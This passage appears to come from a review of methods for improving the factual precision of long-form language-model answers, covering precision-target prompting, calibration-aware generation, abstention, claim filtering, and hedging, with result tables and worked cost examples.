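They repeated this for levels from 10% to 100% and then tested the model on 183 other people. The table shows how often its answers met the request.

| Model | 80% requested | 90% requested | 100% requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no level in the prompt | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0% |
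| Original, level in the prompt | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0% |
| Trained, level in the prompt | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

Asking the original model for greater certainty did not help. Training helped at the two higher levels, but the gain at 80% was only five more people out of 183 and could easily be due to chance. Even after training, the model failed most requests at every level.

Strangely, the model met the request for 100% precision more often than the request for 80%, possibly because the strictest request produces very short answers, which have fewer chances to contain an error. An answer with no errors also satisfies the lower levels, so a user who wanted 80% precision would have done better to ask for 100%. Gong and colleagues plot the amount of information as curves but do not give the number of claims kept at each level. They report that at about 90% precision, the trained model's answers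 contained somewhat more claims than the original model's, but acknowledge that the difference is not large.

A precision target also differs from an inclusion threshold. An answer with 16 certainly true claims and four certainly false ones has a precision of 80%, but an inclusion threshold would exclude the four false claims because it applies to each claim's probability rather than the average. The wording of the request obscures this difference. The model is asked to give information it is 80% confident in, which sounds like a threshold for each claim, while the test measures the average.

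### Calibration-aware generation

Luo and colleagues use the fact that reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Their method, calibration-aware generation, lets the model consider doubtful facts in its reasoning but trains it to keep them out of the answer:

1. The model writes its reasoning and an answer to each of 5,000 questions from a Reddit forum.
2. VeriScore checks the claims in each reasoning step against search results. A step is "reliable" if the supported share reaches a threshold τ, and "unreliable" if it does not.
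3. GPT-5 rewrites the answer so that its facts come only from reliable steps. It removes or softens everything else and adds nothing new.
4. In the supervised stage, the model trains on the labelled reasoning followed by the rewritten answer.
5. In a further stage for smaller models, called distillation, the model writes its own labelled reasoning and answers. It then learns to match the word probabilities of a larger model that has already completed the supervised stage.

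After training, the model writes the labels itself, without a search engine. In a check of 1,000 training answers, rewriting raised average precision from 67.8% to 79.8%. GPT-5 judged that 96% of the rewritten answers added nothing to the original reasoning and answer.

The table shows averages for Qwen3-4B over five sets of questions, with recall measured against the target K.

| Version | Precision | Recall | F1@K |
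|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.09 | 74.97 | 60.60 |
| Trained to decline whole answers | 40.37 | 41.20 | 37.87 |
| After the supervised stage | 64.08 | 68.71 | 63.23 |
| After distillation | 64.99 | 73.09 | 66.10 |

The supervised stage raised precision by 9 points and lowered recall by 6. Distillation restored most of the lost recall without lowering precision. The two reinforcement learning rewards that Luo and colleagues re-tested left this model slightly below its original score.

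The final answers were 56% shorter than the originals, yet recall fell by less than 2 points. Some of the missing text was probably filler or false claims. But recall stops rising at K supported claims, so an answer cut from 2K supported claims to K loses half of them with no change in recall. The loss of detail could therefore be larger than the table suggests.

Both the labels and the rewriting seem to matter. For Qwen3-14B, the supervised stage raised average F1@K from 67.5 to 73.1. Using the labels with the original answers raised it only to 68.0, and using the rewritten answers without labels raised it to 69.7. Luo and colleagues also changed labels while the model was generating text. Marking unreliable steps as reliable made its answers longer, and the opposite change made them shorter, so the model uses the labels to decide what to include.

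The best values of τ were around 0.4 to 0.5. If τ were the inclusion threshold for a single claim, these values would treat a false claim as no more harmful than a missing fact. They reflect F1@K, which is lenient towards risky claims while an answer is below its target, rather than what a patient or a lawyer would want. A stricter user can't simply raise τ, because it determines the training labels.

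The method also can't give a model knowledge it lacks. On biographies, Qwen3-4B's precision rose from 26.3% to 33.5%, so about two-thirds of its claims were still unsupported. VeriScore supplied both the training labels and the final scores, and nobody checked the trained models' answers by hand.

### Declining the whole answer

Whole-answer abstention did so badly in this comparison partly because of the scoring. Declining the questions a model knows least about should raise the precision of the remaining answers, but Qwen3-4B's average precision fell by 15 points, probably because every refusal counted as zero. FActScore, by contrast, leaves refusals out of the average. Recall fell from 75% to 41%, as it would if the model declined 45% of the questions and answered the others as fully as before. Precision on the answered questions would then be about 73%, well above the original 55%.

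Giving a refusal the lowest possible score is hard to justify. For a reader with c = 6g, a refusal is worth 0, while the whole of answer B is worth −5g. Almost any reader should prefer a refusal to a biography in which most of the claims are false.

When an answer mixes reliable and unreliable claims, leaving out the unreliable ones is still better than withholding the whole answer. Withholding answer B avoids 15 false claims but loses 85 true ones, while the selective answer avoids 13 false claims and loses 27 true ones. If no claim is reliable enough to keep, leaving out claims amounts to declining to answer. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter removed everything GPT-4 had written about the Colombian high jumper Luis Guillermo Rivera, and the user received a suggestion to try a search engine.

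### What filtering removes

A filter that judges claims separately can remove a claim that another depends on. If it deletes the title of a film but keeps the claim that Taylor Hackford directed it, the remaining claim is true but useless. The problem is worse in mathematics, where each step may depend on earlier ones. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) describes a filter that treats the claims in a solution as a network and keeps or removes connected parts. The filter made 90% of the solutions correct and coherent while keeping nearly 80% of the claims, so it is possible to preserve the connections without losing much detail.

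Filters also tend to remove specific facts and keep general ones. GPT-4's biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy included his date and place of birth and his three nominations for a Governor General's Award. The filtered version drops all of this but keeps the statement that he covered national and international news. The scoring method makes this likely, because five new answers will support a vague statement more often than a date. Rare facts can also score low even when they are correct, because a model may mention one in only one answer out of six.

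A rare fact can still be important. A warning about a little-known drug interaction may be the most useful sentence in a medical answer. If leaving out a true warning is nine times as harmful as including a false one, then g = 9c and the inclusion threshold for that warning is 10%. For a routine detail in the same answer, the threshold might be 90%. The three methods rank or label claims by how likely each is to be true, without accounting for its importance.

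### Hedging instead of deleting

A model can also keep a doubtful claim and mark it with a hedge such as "possibly". Readers can then check the claim or decide for themselves whether it is certain enough to use, whereas if the model deletes it, they can't tell that anything was left out.

Hedging an uncertain claim can help if it reduces the harm from a false claim by a larger proportion than the gain from a true one, for example because readers check hedged claims before they act on them. If it reduces both by the same proportion, hedging is never the best choice. The reader would be better off with a plain statement when the claim's probability of being true is above the usual threshold for including it, and with no claim when it is below.

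Suppose a hedge keeps half the gain and a fifth of the harm, and c = 6g as before. A claim with an 80% chance of being true is then worth −0.4g if stated plainly, 0.16g if hedged, and 0 if omitted. With these numbers, the model should state a claim plainly if its chance of being true is above about 91%, hedge it between 71% and 91%, and omit it below that.

A hedge has to convey accurately how uncertain a claim is, and current models' hedges do not reliably do this. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* cites findings that models hedge rarely, because they tend toward helpful and decisive answers, and that they use hedging words inconsistently. Preference tuning may contribute to this, since some reward models score confident answers higher.

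Training can improve a model's calibration. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) taught Llama 2 7B to add phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance of..." to its long answers. They then used reinforcement learning to reward answers that let a reader answer related questions with well-calibrated confidence. In automated and human tests, the resulting model was much better calibrated than models tuned for factuality, at similar accuracy. This reward is sensible because it depends on what readers can conclude from the text, not just on whether the model's stated probabilities are correct.

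*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a way to add hedges to a finished answer. A program finds hedging words that match the model's confidence, and a language model rewrites the answer to include them. However, a group of language models rated how much confidence each word conveys, and people may understand a word like "probably" differently.

Another option is to make the claim less specific. If a model has low confidence that someone was born in 1942, it can write that he was born in the 1940s. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) reports that replacing uncertain answers with more general ones improved accuracy on two sets of short factual questions. The reader gets a usable fact without having to interpret a probability, though doing this too often produces answers that are true but uninformative.

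Claim-counting evaluators can misjudge both hedged and vague claims. If an evaluator drops the word "possibly" when splitting an answer into claims, a hedged false claim counts as an ordinary error. "Born in the 1940s" counts as one supported claim, the same as an exact date, so the score doesn't reflect the lost detail. Training on such scores would teach a model to be vague rather than to express doubt.

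It is usually better to leave out an uncertain minor detail than to hedge it, because a long answer full of hedges takes more effort to read and few readers will check every uncertain claim. But a possible drug interaction is better included and marked as uncertain, because a reader who never sees the warning won't know to ask a pharmacist about it.
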